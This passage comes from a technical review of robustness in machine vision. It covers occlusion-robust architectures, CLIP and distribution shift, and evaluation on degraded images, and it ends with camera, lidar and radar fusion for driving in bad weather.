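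Kortylewski and colleagues trained both networks on photographs of fully visible vehicles, then pasted other objects over the test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for VGG-16 and for the best Compositional Network, which combines features from two layers.

| Share of the vehicle hidden | VGG-16 | Compositional Network |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| 20 to 40 per cent | 93.8 | 97.9 |
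| 40 to 60 per cent | 79.6 | 94.6 |
| 60 to 80 per cent | 62.2 | 88.4 |

The Compositional Network also outperformed VGG-16 on photographs in which real objects hid the vehicles. When both networks had trained on visible vehicles from the same collection, the Compositional Network scored 86.3 per cent at the hardest level and VGG-16 scored 63.0. That level has only 73 photographs, so the difference is 17 photographs.

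Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended the work in a longer paper, also titled *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. They found that the network's robustness depended on its training as well as its structure. One part of the training loss rewards separating the classes, and another rewards detectors and templates that describe the training features well. Without the second part, accuracy on the most heavily hidden vehicles fell from 83.3 to 58.3 per cent with the same network structure.

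Their results also partly support the reply that better networks can learn to handle occlusion by themselves. After training on images with pasted objects and patches, the newer ResNeXt averaged 94.1 per cent across the levels of real occlusion, compared with 95.0 for a Compositional Network built on ResNeXt and trained on the same images. At the hardest level, their scores differed by two photographs. But the Compositional Network reached 93.5 per cent even when trained only on unoccluded vehicles from a different collection. Explicit parts greatly reduced the need for training images with occlusion, but added little once such images were available.

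### Analysis by synthesis

A template made for one viewing direction fits poorly when the camera views the object from a direction between templates. A three-dimensional model can produce the expected view from any direction. Analysis by synthesis starts with an estimate of what is in the scene, uses such a model to render it, compares the rendered image with the photograph and corrects the estimate.

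Rendering pixels makes the comparison difficult because a red hatchback and a white saloon differ at nearly every pixel, even in the same pose. In *NeMo*, Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021) rendered a network's features instead. They trained the network to give similar features to the same part of different cars, and different features to different parts, such as the front and back tyres. They then attached these features to points on a three-dimensional object model, which can be as crude as a box.

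Given a photograph and the object's class, NeMo estimates the object's pose as follows:

1. The network extracts features from the photograph.
2. The program renders the model's features in 144 starting poses and keeps the pose that matches best.
3. It compares the rendered features with those in the photograph. Where the object model fits badly, a background model can take over, which limits the effect of anything in front of the object.
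4. It adjusts the three rotation angles to reduce the mismatch, renders the object again and repeats the comparison.

With $f_i$ for the photograph's features at position $i$, $\theta_i(m)$ for the features rendered in pose $m$ and $\beta$ for the background features, a simplified form of the mismatch is

$$\sum_{i\in\text{object}}\min\big(\|f_i-\theta_i(m)\|^2,\ \|f_i-\beta\|^2\big)+\sum_{i\notin\text{object}}\|f_i-\beta\|^2$$

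When 40 to 60 per cent of the object was hidden, NeMo estimated its pose to within 10 degrees in 34.5 per cent of images, compared with 18.6 per cent for the best standard method. NeMo's advantage was smaller on fully visible objects. It beat the standard methods at the 10-degree limit, but at 30 degrees the best of them did better, scoring 89.4 per cent to NeMo's 86.7.

Wang and colleagues also trained the methods only on front and rear views and tested them on side views. NeMo did significantly better than the standard methods, and for some kinds of object it was about as accurate on side views as on front and rear views. This is direct evidence that a three-dimensional model helps with unfamiliar viewpoints, though only for rigid objects such as cars.

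NeMo took about eight seconds per image on one graphics processor. A car at 30 mph travels more than 100 metres in that time. NeMo also needs the object's class, position and size as input. Repeating the search for each possible class could identify the right one, but would take about a minute and a half for 12 classes.

Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, avoided this search when classifying. NOVUM represents each class as a box covered with about 1,100 small blobs, each with its own feature vector. To classify a photograph, it matches each region's features $f_i$ to the closest blob $C_k$ of the class or the closest background feature $\beta_n$, and adds up the similarities:

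$$S_y=\sum_i\max\Big(\max_{k}f_i\cdot C_k,\ \max_n f_i\cdot\beta_n\Big)$$

The formula does not use where the blobs are on the box, so NOVUM can classify about 50 images a second. It renders the box only to estimate the pose, which takes about a fifth of a second.

Jesslen and colleagues tested NOVUM on photographs of ten kinds of object with unusual poses, shapes, backgrounds, textures or weather. NOVUM classified 85.2 per cent of them correctly, and the best of four standard networks classified 64.2 per cent correctly. But NOVUM was hardly better at estimating pose. Its estimates were within 30 degrees of the true pose for 52.9 per cent of the images, compared with 51.8 per cent for the best standard network.

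With 60 to 80 per cent of the object hidden, NOVUM scored 59.2 per cent with its blobs arranged as a box and 59.0 per cent with them arranged as a sphere, which fits most vehicles poorly. With a single feature vector per class, it scored 44.0 per cent. Much of NOVUM's robustness in classification therefore seems to come from having separate features for many parts rather than from an accurate three-dimensional shape.

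### Generative classifiers

NeMo and Compositional Networks estimate how probable a network's features are for each kind of object. A generative classifier can do this with the image itself. An ordinary classifier estimates $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. A generative classifier estimates how probable the image is under each label, and by Bayes' rule chooses

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\,P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

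Image generators based on diffusion learn to remove noise from pictures, guided by a description. To use one as a classifier, a program adds known noise $\epsilon$ to the photograph and asks the generator to predict that noise given "a photo of a cat", then "a photo of a dog", and so on. If the labels are equally common, it picks the one with the smallest average error:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\big\|^2\Big]$$

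Here $x_t$ is the photograph with noise of strength $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction. The error approximately measures how improbable the image is under each label.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported in 2023 that a classifier made from the image generator Imagen had a shape bias of 99 per cent on cue-conflict images, where ordinary ImageNet networks usually follow texture. The noise added to images during Imagen's training may explain much of this, because it destroys fine texture before it destroys outlines. They also found that training an ordinary network on similarly noisy images made it rely much more on shape.

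Generative classifiers may also depend less on shortcuts. If an ordinary network can tell cows from camels by the grass or sand, training does little to make it learn the animals' shapes. A generative model has to learn both the shapes and the backgrounds because it must model the whole image. But it still uses the background as evidence, so a strong link between camels and sand can outweigh a less reliable shape cue.

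Li, Kumar and Pathak reported in 2025 that generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones on five standard tests of distribution shift in images and text, and were less affected by misleading cues. The main obstacle is computing time. With 1,000 labels and 100 noisy copies of a photograph for each, a program must run the generator 100,000 times, while an ordinary classifier runs once. Discarding unlikely labels early reduces the number of runs, but the program still has to run a large network many times per image.

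### The human visual diet

People may cope with new combinations partly because of what they see while learning. A child sees a few rooms many times, from different positions and in changing light, while an internet dataset typically has one photograph each of a huge number of places. Madan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*, tested how much this difference matters.

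The researchers made computer models of 1,288 real rooms and rendered them with controlled changes in lighting, surface materials and camera height. For each kind of change, they made five non-overlapping sets of images, so a wood or fabric in one set never appeared in another. They trained a ResNet-18 on one to four of the sets and tested it on the fifth. They kept the number of training images the same, so any gain came from the greater variety of the images.

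| What was new in the test images | Accuracy after training on one set (per cent) | After training on four sets (per cent) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lighting | 85 | 94 |
| Materials | 64 | 89 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 73 |

Rendering the rooms with different materials helped more with new materials than using style transfer to change the colours and textures of finished images. In most cases, accuracy was at least 10 per cent lower when the training images varied in something other than what changed in the test.

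Madan and colleagues also built a network that uses both the object and the room around it. Heavily blurring the room lowered the network's accuracy on new materials from 94 to 83 per cent. The surroundings helped here because the training and test rooms had the same kinds of layout, but they could also cause errors in the same way as the monkey's guitar.

Finally, they trained networks only on rendered images and tested them on real photographs. Their network scored 69 per cent, and the best competing method scored 51. The photographs came from rooms that the researchers had also reconstructed for the rendered dataset, so the test shows that the network can transfer from rendered to real images, but it is little evidence of how the network would perform in unfamiliar rooms. Changes in viewpoint were still the hardest to handle, even with varied training, which gives some support for building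 three-dimensional structure into the model.

### Why standard networks remain in use

Models with built-in structure need information that ordinary image collections lack. NeMo and NOVUM need training images labelled with each object's three-dimensional pose, while a standard classifier needs only a category label for each image. They are therefore hard to train on the huge web collections that now supply most of the variety in training data. NOVUM's comparison with four standard networks did not include a vision-language model trained on such a collection, so its lead of 21 percentage points may not hold against current systems.

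Most of the successes involve a small number of rigid objects. NOVUM's tests covered 10 or 12 classes, and Jesslen and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed boxes are poorly suited to classes whose shapes vary. A box does not represent how a pedestrian's shape changes when they bend, sit or push a bicycle. Kortylewski and colleagues tried Compositional Networks on 100 ImageNet classes and found a smaller advantage. With 60 to 80 per cent of the object hidden, the Compositional Network scored 16.0 per cent, and a ResNeXt trained with random patches masked out scored 10.5 per cent. On fully visible objects, the ResNeXt scored 97.1 per cent and the Compositional Network 94.2 per cent.

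## Large pretrained models and what they changed, 2021 to 2026

The web holds far more images than researchers could label by hand, and many come with text. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP and its successors were the first models to make large gains on several natural distribution shifts at once, and researchers still disagree about why.

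### Learning from captions

CLIP uses one network to embed images and another to embed texts. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model is trained to pick which of 32,768 randomly sampled texts came with a given image.

Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ the embedding of text $j$, both scaled to length 1, so that $u_i\cdot v_j$ measures how similar they are. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss for choosing texts is

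$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text. The small number $\tau$ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects that probability. A matching term trains the model to choose the right image for each text. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because minimizing it raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of false ones.

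The large number of wrong captions makes the task hard. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with every other, the right caption gets a probability of 98.7 per cent against two others, but 0.45 per cent against 32,767. A batch of that size may contain hundreds of captions about dogs, so the model also has to learn what distinguishes one picture of a dog from another.

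CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a description of each label, such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no labelled examples for the task. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

### CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet

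The CLIP paper by Radford and colleagues compared a large CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 (the repeated test set) | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ObjectNet (unusual views and places) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
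| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled ResNet-50) | 2.7 | 77.1 |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs in the last row because they fooled a close relative of ResNet-101, so that row exaggerates the difference. The other rows don't have this problem. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also places OpenAI's zero-shot models well above the usual trend on these five shifts, so they have high effective robustness.

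OpenAI suggested that ordinary networks "cheat" on benchmarks, like a student who revises only from past exam papers. To test this, it fitted a new final layer for CLIP to ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 per cent, but average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve, because the extra training had taught the model patterns that held only in ImageNet.

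CLIP was still less accurate on images unlike those in its training data. It could read printed text but recognised only 88 per cent of the handwritten digits in a standard test, compared with 99.75 per cent for people. It was also much less accurate on severely corrupted photographs, a problem that the adaptation method Mint is designed to reduce.

### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, the source of those images, the use of language in training, the use of written descriptions in testing, and the contrastive loss.

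They ruled out size on the basis of earlier work, including the experiments by Taori and colleagues with subsets of ImageNet.

To test the effect of language, researchers needed images with both labels and natural captions. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training photographs. They then trained one network on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the ordinary labels. Both networks fell on roughly the same trend, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's models. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP made the caption-trained model more accurate but did not increase its effective robustness.

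The researchers also tried to match CLIP's robustness using almost no language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr images, without captions, to recognise altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million images with exactly one match. The matched names served as labels for a second round of training.

| Training on the same 15 million images | ImageNet accuracy (per cent) | Average on shifted tests (per cent) |
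|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP, using full captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images alone, then labels from matched names | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

In more than a hundred experiments, Fang and colleagues changed the descriptions used in testing by varying the wording, using synonyms and even adding random words. Some versions raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. A calculation with the ImageNetV2 trend from Recht and colleagues shows how this can happen. A model that scores 76 per cent on ImageNet should score about 64.2 on ImageNetV2. If it replaces a fifth of its answers with random guesses, its scores fall to about 60.8 on ImageNet and 51.3 on ImageNetV2. The trend predicts an ImageNetV2 score of only 47.3 for a model that scores 60.8 on ImageNet, so guessing raises the model's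 measured effective robustness by four points.

Contrastive losses did not explain the result either, since several networks trained with them on ImageNet images had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues attributed the robustness almost entirely to the source of the training images. Language helped indirectly, because captions let OpenAI collect varied images without paying people to label them.

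These experiments are good evidence against a special benefit from language, at least at the scale tested. The network trained on Flickr captions reached only 31.5 per cent on ImageNet, so the experiments could have missed an effect that appears in much stronger models. They also do not establish that diversity explains why one source is better than another, because Fang and colleagues compared different collections but did not vary diversity by itself.

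A training collection may contain images like those in the tests. For a model trained on thousands of sketches, another sketch is not a distribution shift. To test how much this matters, Mayilvahanan and colleagues in 2023 took a web collection of 400 million images and removed those most similar to the test images, until the rest were no closer to the tests than ImageNet's training photographs are. CLIP models trained on the remaining images lost accuracy on some tests but stayed accurate overall, so near-copies can't explain most of the gain.

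In 2024 the same group removed whole styles from CLIP's training data instead of individual lookalikes. They trained the model only on natural photographs and found that a significant part of its usual accuracy on drawings and other renditions had come from such pictures in that data. Together the two studies suggest that CLIP can recognise images unlike its training examples, but less well than the table of scores implies. Its lead on ObjectNet, which consists of ordinary photographs, is more likely due to a greater variety of training photographs than to drawings.

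### Losing robustness through fine-tuning

Engineers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, meaning they continue training it on labelled images for their own task. Andreassen and colleagues, in a 2021 study cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness falls almost continuously during fine-tuning. A company could therefore start with a robust model, fine-tune it on daytime road images and end up with one that does little better at night than an ordinary network of the same accuracy.

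Fine-tuning reinforces any cue that works on the new training images, including shortcuts. OpenAI's test is an example, since only the final layer of the network changed. Adjusting the whole network can also damage features that the new images don't activate, an effect Kumar and colleagues analysed in 2022.

A model with a single feature shows how the damage occurs. Suppose the feature responds with strength $b_p$ to a cat in a photograph and $b_s$ to a cat in a sketch, and the network multiplies this strength by a final weight $v$ to get a score. Both strengths are 1 after pretraining, and the correct score for a cat is 1. An engineer resets $v$ to 0 and trains on photographs only. If the feature is held fixed during training, $v$ rises to 1 and the network scores cats correctly in both photographs and sketches.

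If training can also change the feature, $v$ and $b_p$ rise together. With small steps, $b_p^2-v^2$ stays equal to 1, and training stops when the score for photographs is right:

$$v\,b_p=1,\qquad b_p^2-v^2=1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v\approx0.79,\; b_p\approx1.27$$

Photographs now get the correct score. The training included no sketches, so $b_s$ is still 1 and sketches score only 0.79. The loss on the training images is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the damage.

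Across ten tests of distribution shift, Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting every weight of a pretrained model gave 2 per cent higher accuracy on ordinary images than training only the final layer, but 7 per cent lower accuracy on shifted ones. They reduced the drop by training the final layer first and then adjusting all the weights. The final layer already fits the existing features when the rest of the network starts to change, so the remaining error is smaller and changes those features less.

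Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy in 2021. They kept the weights of the original zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, and averaged them with the fine-tuned weights, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. Here the fine-tuned network started from the original, and its weights are still close to the original's. Over such a small distance, scores change roughly in proportion to the weights, so the averaged network's scores are close to the average of the two networks' scores. Suppose a positive score means the right answer. On an ordinary photograph from the new task, the original scores −1 and the fine-tuned network 3. On a sketch, the original scores 3 and the fine-tuned network −1. Each network gets one image wrong, but the averaged network scores about 1 on both and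 gets both right.

On five shifted versions of ImageNet, averaging raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and it raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The result is one network of the usual size, so it takes no longer to run. Averaging fails when the network that is wrong is also much more confident. In the example, a score of −4 from the fine-tuned network on the sketch would outweigh the original network's score of 3. Choosing the best $\alpha$ requires some shifted images, which engineers may not have.

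### People and networks on distorted images

By 2021, there were enough networks trained on very large datasets to repeat the earlier comparisons between people and machines. Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of distorted images, and recorded 85,120 human answers. Twelve sets contained images with degradations such as noise and blur, at several strengths. The other five contained sketches, outlines, silhouettes, pictures in the style of a painting, and cue-conflict images.

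The best models matched or beat people on most of the 17 datasets. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average across all of them. The amount of training data had the largest effect. Conventional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a small vision transformer trained on about one million, even though the transformer's design is newer.

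As in the 2018 experiment, people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, which made for a fair comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. A driver can look at an unclear shape for longer and more than once, so a network that matches people in this test may still be less accurate than a driver on the road.

Equal accuracy can also conceal different mistakes. If two observers are each right on 95 per cent of images, they must agree on whether at least 90 per cent are right or wrong, even if they never miss the same image. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

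$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

Here $o$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $e$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two observers who are each 95 per cent accurate, $e$ is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$. If each misses 50 of 1,000 images and they have 30 misses in common, they agree on 960 images, so $\kappa$ is 0.58. If they have none in common, $\kappa$ is slightly below zero.

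Models tended to make the same errors, even when their designs and training methods differed, and these errors were different from people's. Training on more data brought the models' errors closer to people's on many of the image sets, but not all. The difference matters when a person supervises a model, because the person will often misjudge which images the model is likely to get wrong. The errors that models share also weaken the case for using a second network as a backup, since it may fail on the same images as the first.

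### LAION-C

Training sets of hundreds of millions of web images already include blurred, foggy and badly compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C, the standard corruption test from 2019, therefore no longer measures how well models trained on such sets handle unfamiliar kinds of damage. They easily found examples of ImageNet-C's kinds of damage in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train many vision-language models.

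Their replacement uses six distortions that photographers and websites are unlikely to produce:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and displaces its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
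- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid lighter and darker.

The researchers applied each one at five strengths to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair. With 273 photographs per category, this makes just over 130,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models on the full set and two general vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on part of it.

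Average accuracy stayed near or above 60 per cent on ImageNet-C but was much lower on LAION-C. Among nine models pretrained on LAION images, scores on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other common tests, so LAION-C better separates strong models from weak ones. GPT-4o and Gemini also had considerable difficulty with it.

An image can be hard to recognize because it has lost information, so low scores do not prove that the distortions are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues had also set the highest distortion strength so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. They separately compared the statistics of each test's features with those of LAION's images, and found a distance of about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports their argument, although the features came from a CLIP model,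 one of the kinds of model under discussion.

Nineteen people took the same test in a darkened laboratory and gave 11,400 answers. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, more than twelve times as long as in the 2021 study, and earned a bonus for doing well. The best models still matched or outperformed the best people. This is stronger evidence that networks can recognise objects despite unfamiliar distortions than the 2021 result was, but it covers only artificial patterns and 16 broad categories. Li and colleagues intend the distortions to represent unforeseen problems, but nobody knows how well accuracy on a mosaic predicts accuracy on a scene such as a road covered in wet leaves.

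### Vision-language models and degraded images

Models that answer questions about images can fail in ways that an ordinary classifier can't, because their answers also depend on the words they are given. OpenAI gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of labels that included "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32 per cent of the people aged 20 or under in one of the offensive categories. Adding the label "child" to the list reduced this to about 9 per cent.

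Training on captions also teaches some visual skills better than others. Captions usually name what a picture shows but rarely give the number of objects or their distance. OpenAI reported that CLIP did only slightly better than guessing when counting objects or judging the distance to the nearest car. In 2024 Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave four leading vision-language models tasks that are trivial for people, such as judging whether two circles overlap or counting how many times two lines cross. The models averaged less than 60 per cent accuracy. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the result may not apply to current systems.

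Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how degraded images affect a question-answering model. The model may answer "Is the road grey?" correctly from general knowledge even if the picture is black, so a correct answer before and after degradation is little evidence about its vision. Degradation can also turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck, which offsets a real failure on another question.

Paired evaluation deals with the second problem by comparing the answers to the same image before and after a change. Wei and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper develops the method for image classifiers, sort the pairs into five groups: right both times ($k$), right then wrong ($h$), wrong then right ($r$), the same wrong answer twice ($s$), and two different wrong answers ($w$). If the letters stand for shares of all images, then

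$$\text{fall in accuracy}=h-r,\qquad \text{share of changed answers}=h+r+w$$

Suppose two models each classify 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and 850 after the images are blurred. The first model gets 50 images newly wrong and none newly right. The second gets 140 newly wrong and 90 newly right. Both lose five percentage points of accuracy, but the second is far less stable. From the totals alone, one can conclude only that each model classifies between 750 and 850 images correctly both times.

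Wei and colleagues asked how much of this detail a test report needs. They assumed that the report already lists the clean and degraded results but does not link them image by image. Adding the number of images in each class that the model classified correctly both times gives the tightest possible limits on how many correct answers lost so much confidence that the system would reject them. The other four counts cannot improve those limits, but they can narrow the limits on a more dangerous case, in which the system accepts a correct answer on the clean image and a wrong one on the degraded image. They did so in 195 of the 450 combinations of model and condition that the researchers examined.

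Pairing also shows that whether a model fails depends partly on the individual image. Wei and colleagues used each photograph's results under synthetic corruption to predict whether a model would fail on a recaptured copy. For mild recapture from a screen, about 85 per cent of the time the method gave a higher risk score to a photograph the model later failed on than to one it recognised. When the researchers swapped scores among photographs of the same class, this fell to about 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. For prints, it fell from 80 to 58 per cent. On the most severely degraded prints, even the unswapped scores reached only 51 per cent, so the method works best where failures are still uncommon.

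Some of the 44 models in these tests were trained on images and text, but all chose from a fixed list of labels. People have not yet checked whether the object is still recognisable in every recaptured picture, so some of the failures may come from faults in the test. Wei and colleagues cite two other benchmarks from 2026 that track changes in individual answers. VLM-RobustBench counts harmful and helpful changes in the answers of vision-language models, and Bench-C measures changes in correctness and confidence under corruption.

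### Video generation and continual learning

Researchers also disagree about what should follow models like CLIP. In the August 2026 white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Robert Geirhos argues for training large models to generate video. He thinks classification is too easy a task to prevent shortcuts, whereas training penalises a generator for getting the object, the background, the light or the shadows wrong. He adds that still images are a special case of video, and that larger models and datasets will probably improve video generators as they improved language models.

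His main evidence is experiments with Veo 3, Google's video generator. Given an image and an instruction, Veo 3 could find edges, separate objects, sharpen a blurred image and solve simple mazes, although nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks. This is good evidence that video training produces a wide range of visual skills, but much weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the white paper reports no test of whether the model keeps these skills on images from unfamiliar conditions. The earlier results on generative classifiers, which rely more on shape than ordinary networks do, offer some indirect support.

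A hard training task may still give little weight to the parts of a scene that matter most. A distant pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 60 high covers less than 0.1 per cent of a high-definition frame. If the training loss counts every pixel equally, a video generator could leave her out with almost no increase in loss. Learning to predict its training videos also includes learning which things usually appear together, so a generator trained mostly on cows standing on grass could draw a poor cow on a beach. Experiments are needed to show whether video models avoid such errors better than CLIP.

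In the same white paper, Yuki Asano instead attributes the problem to the way today's models learn from a large fixed collection and then stop. When the world changes, engineers collect more data and train again. He wants a system that learns continuously from what it sees, without labels, detects when something is new, selects which parts of itself to change and keeps what is still useful. It would have separate components for perception, for a model of the surrounding space, for memory and for communication with other systems, each changing at its own pace. He doubts that larger versions of present models will be enough, though he calls scaling up video generators a reasonable bet for practical purposes.

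Continual learning would address distribution shift directly. A car that had never driven in snow could learn from its first winter, whereas a fixed model needs enough snow in its training data. But Asano presents no experiments, and results from test-time adaptation give reasons for caution. Methods such as Tent can reinforce their own mistakes, and a system that keeps learning for years would have more time to accumulate them. The system would also differ from the version that engineers tested before release, so they would need a way to check each change before the car relied on it.

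## Driving perception in bad weather, with failed sensors and unfamiliar objects, 2018 to 2026

A car's software can use only what its sensors record, and fog or a low sun can keep them from recording parts of the scene. Many driving systems therefore combine cameras with radar and lidar. Since 2018, researchers have tested how much the extra sensors help in bad weather and what happens when one of them fails.

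### What weather does to each sensor

A low sun can push some of a camera's pixels to their maximum reading while the pixels that show the shaded road stay almost black. The ratio between the brightest and darkest light that a camera can record in one picture is measured in decibels. Car cameras typically reach 120 to 140 decibels, or one million to ten million to one, according to Frontiers Journals' *Vision Sensing for Intelligent Driving* (2026), a summary of a paper by Gong and Zhong. Even this range is too small for some driving scenes.

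Camera images are noisier in the dark because each pixel collects fewer photons. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the count varies randomly by about $\sqrt N$, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 photons and 10 per cent for 100. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so both work in the dark.

In fog, droplets scatter light out of its path. If $\beta$ is the strength of the scattering per metre, the share of an object's contrast that reaches a camera from distance $d$, and the share of a lidar pulse that survives the trip there and back, are roughly

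$$\text{camera: } e^{-\beta d}\qquad\qquad \text{lidar: } e^{-2\beta d}$$

Visibility is the distance at which about 5 per cent of the light remains, so $\beta$ is about 3 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 100 metres, a camera gets 22 per cent of the normal contrast from a car 50 metres away, and a lidar gets 5 per cent of its normal return. A lidar can detect a weak pulse more easily than a network can recognise a faint shape, so these figures don't show that the camera is better in fog. But they do explain why lidar doesn't solve the problem of fog. *The Perception System of Intelligent Ground Vehicles in All Weather Conditions*, a review, reports that fog harms lidar more than rain or snow does. Fog also scatters some light back to the sensor, which creates false points. In the tests in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), distance errors were larger for distant objects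 and for those that reflected little light, so a pedestrian in a dark coat is a particularly hard target.

Car radar works much better in fog because its wavelength, about 4 millimetres, is far larger than the droplets. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, and they absorb or scatter some of the signal. *A 94 GHz Millimeter-Wave Radar System for Remote Vehicle Height Measurement* gives a loss of about 3 decibels per kilometre in moderate rain at its frequency, which is slightly higher than that of car radar. At that rate, a signal reflected from a car 100 metres away travels 200 metres and loses 0.6 decibels, or 13 per cent of its power, to the rain.

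Radar's main weakness is that it captures little detail. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With a 10-centimetre antenna, this is about 2.3 degrees, or 4 metres at 100 metres away, so two cars side by side can merge into one. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) also describes "ghost" objects, which appear when radar waves bounce off several surfaces before they return.

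Snowflakes hide objects from cameras and lidar and add false lidar points. Snow, mud or water on a sensor's cover can be worse than the same material in the air, and can weaken radar too. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera*, based on an outdoor test site that ran for several years, found that measurements often stayed degraded after the weather had passed because targets and sensor windows were still wet. The current weather alone therefore isn't enough to determine how well a car's sensors are working. Sensors can also develop internal faults, such as a lidar's laser losing power with age. A strong external laser, such as another car's lidar, can permanently damage a camera's pixels.

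### Combining sensors

Early fusion combines measurements before a network detects objects. For example, a program can find the camera pixel that corresponds to each lidar point and attach the pixel's colour or label to the point. Feature-level fusion uses separate networks to turn camera images and lidar points into two grids of features, often laid out as a map seen from above. It then combines the grids, and another network detects objects in the result. Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and then merges the lists of objects.

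Combining the data earlier lets weak evidence add up. A faint outline and three lidar points may together reveal a pedestrian whom neither detector would report alone. Late fusion misses such cases, but one detector can keep working when the other's sensor fails.

Early and feature-level fusion also depend on accurate alignment. If a camera turns by one degree on its mount, its view shifts by about 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres. If its image is a tenth of a second late, a car crossing at 15 metres per second appears 1.5 metres from its lidar points. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, tested a camera-lidar detector called RoboFusion with each fault. Its mean average precision (average precision averaged over the kinds of object) fell from 69.9 to 58.5 out of 100 when the sensors were misaligned in space,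 and to 40.9 when they were misaligned in time.

A missing sensor can do even more harm. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) introduced RoboBEV, a set of tests for networks that map a car's surroundings from above. They removed one kind of input from two detectors trained on both cameras and lidar. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision out of 100.

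| Input during the test | BEVFusion | TransFusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cameras and lidar | 68.5 | 64.5 |
| Lidar only | 62.5 | 57.6 |
| Cameras, with lidar only for the 90 degrees ahead | 7.9 | 3.4 |

None of the detectors worked once all the lidar data was removed. Yet a version of BEVFusion trained with cameras alone scored 35.6. The images held enough information to find many objects, but the network that combined cameras and lidar had learned to depend on lidar and couldn't use the images without it.

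Engineers can reduce a detector's dependence on any one sensor by hiding data from one of them at random during training. *MambaFusion* (2026), a detector trained this way, kept 85.2 per cent of its mean average precision without cameras and 67.3 per cent without lidar. *ModalPatch* (2026) instead predicts the missing features from earlier frames. When inputs dropped out 30 per cent of the time, this improved several detectors' mean average precision by 11.14 per cent on average. Prediction can fill a short gap, but earlier frames contain no data on anything that has since come into view, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

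Bad data from a sensor may be worse than no data. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, studied L4DR, a detector that uses lidar and radar, on recordings made in real bad weather. When rain, snow or fog completely obscured the camera's view, adding the camera lowered average precision for cars from 59.0 to 55.6.

Their remedy estimates how far to trust each part of the image:

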